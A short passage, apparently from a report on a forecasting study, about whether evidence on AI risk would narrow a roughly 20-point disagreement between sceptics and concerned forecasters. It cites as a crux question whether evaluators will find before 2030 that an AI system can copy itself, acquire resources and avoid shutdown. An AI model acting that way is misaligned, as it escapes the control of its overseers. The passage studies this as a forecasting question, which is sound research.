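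If trust in correction is what divides people, evidence about whether corrections work should gradually bring them together. The participants looked for such evidence, and one of the best questions they found was whether, before 2030, independent evaluators would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only one point on average. Part of the reason is that sceptics who think such a finding unlikely don't expect to change their minds, though they might change them a good deal if it came.
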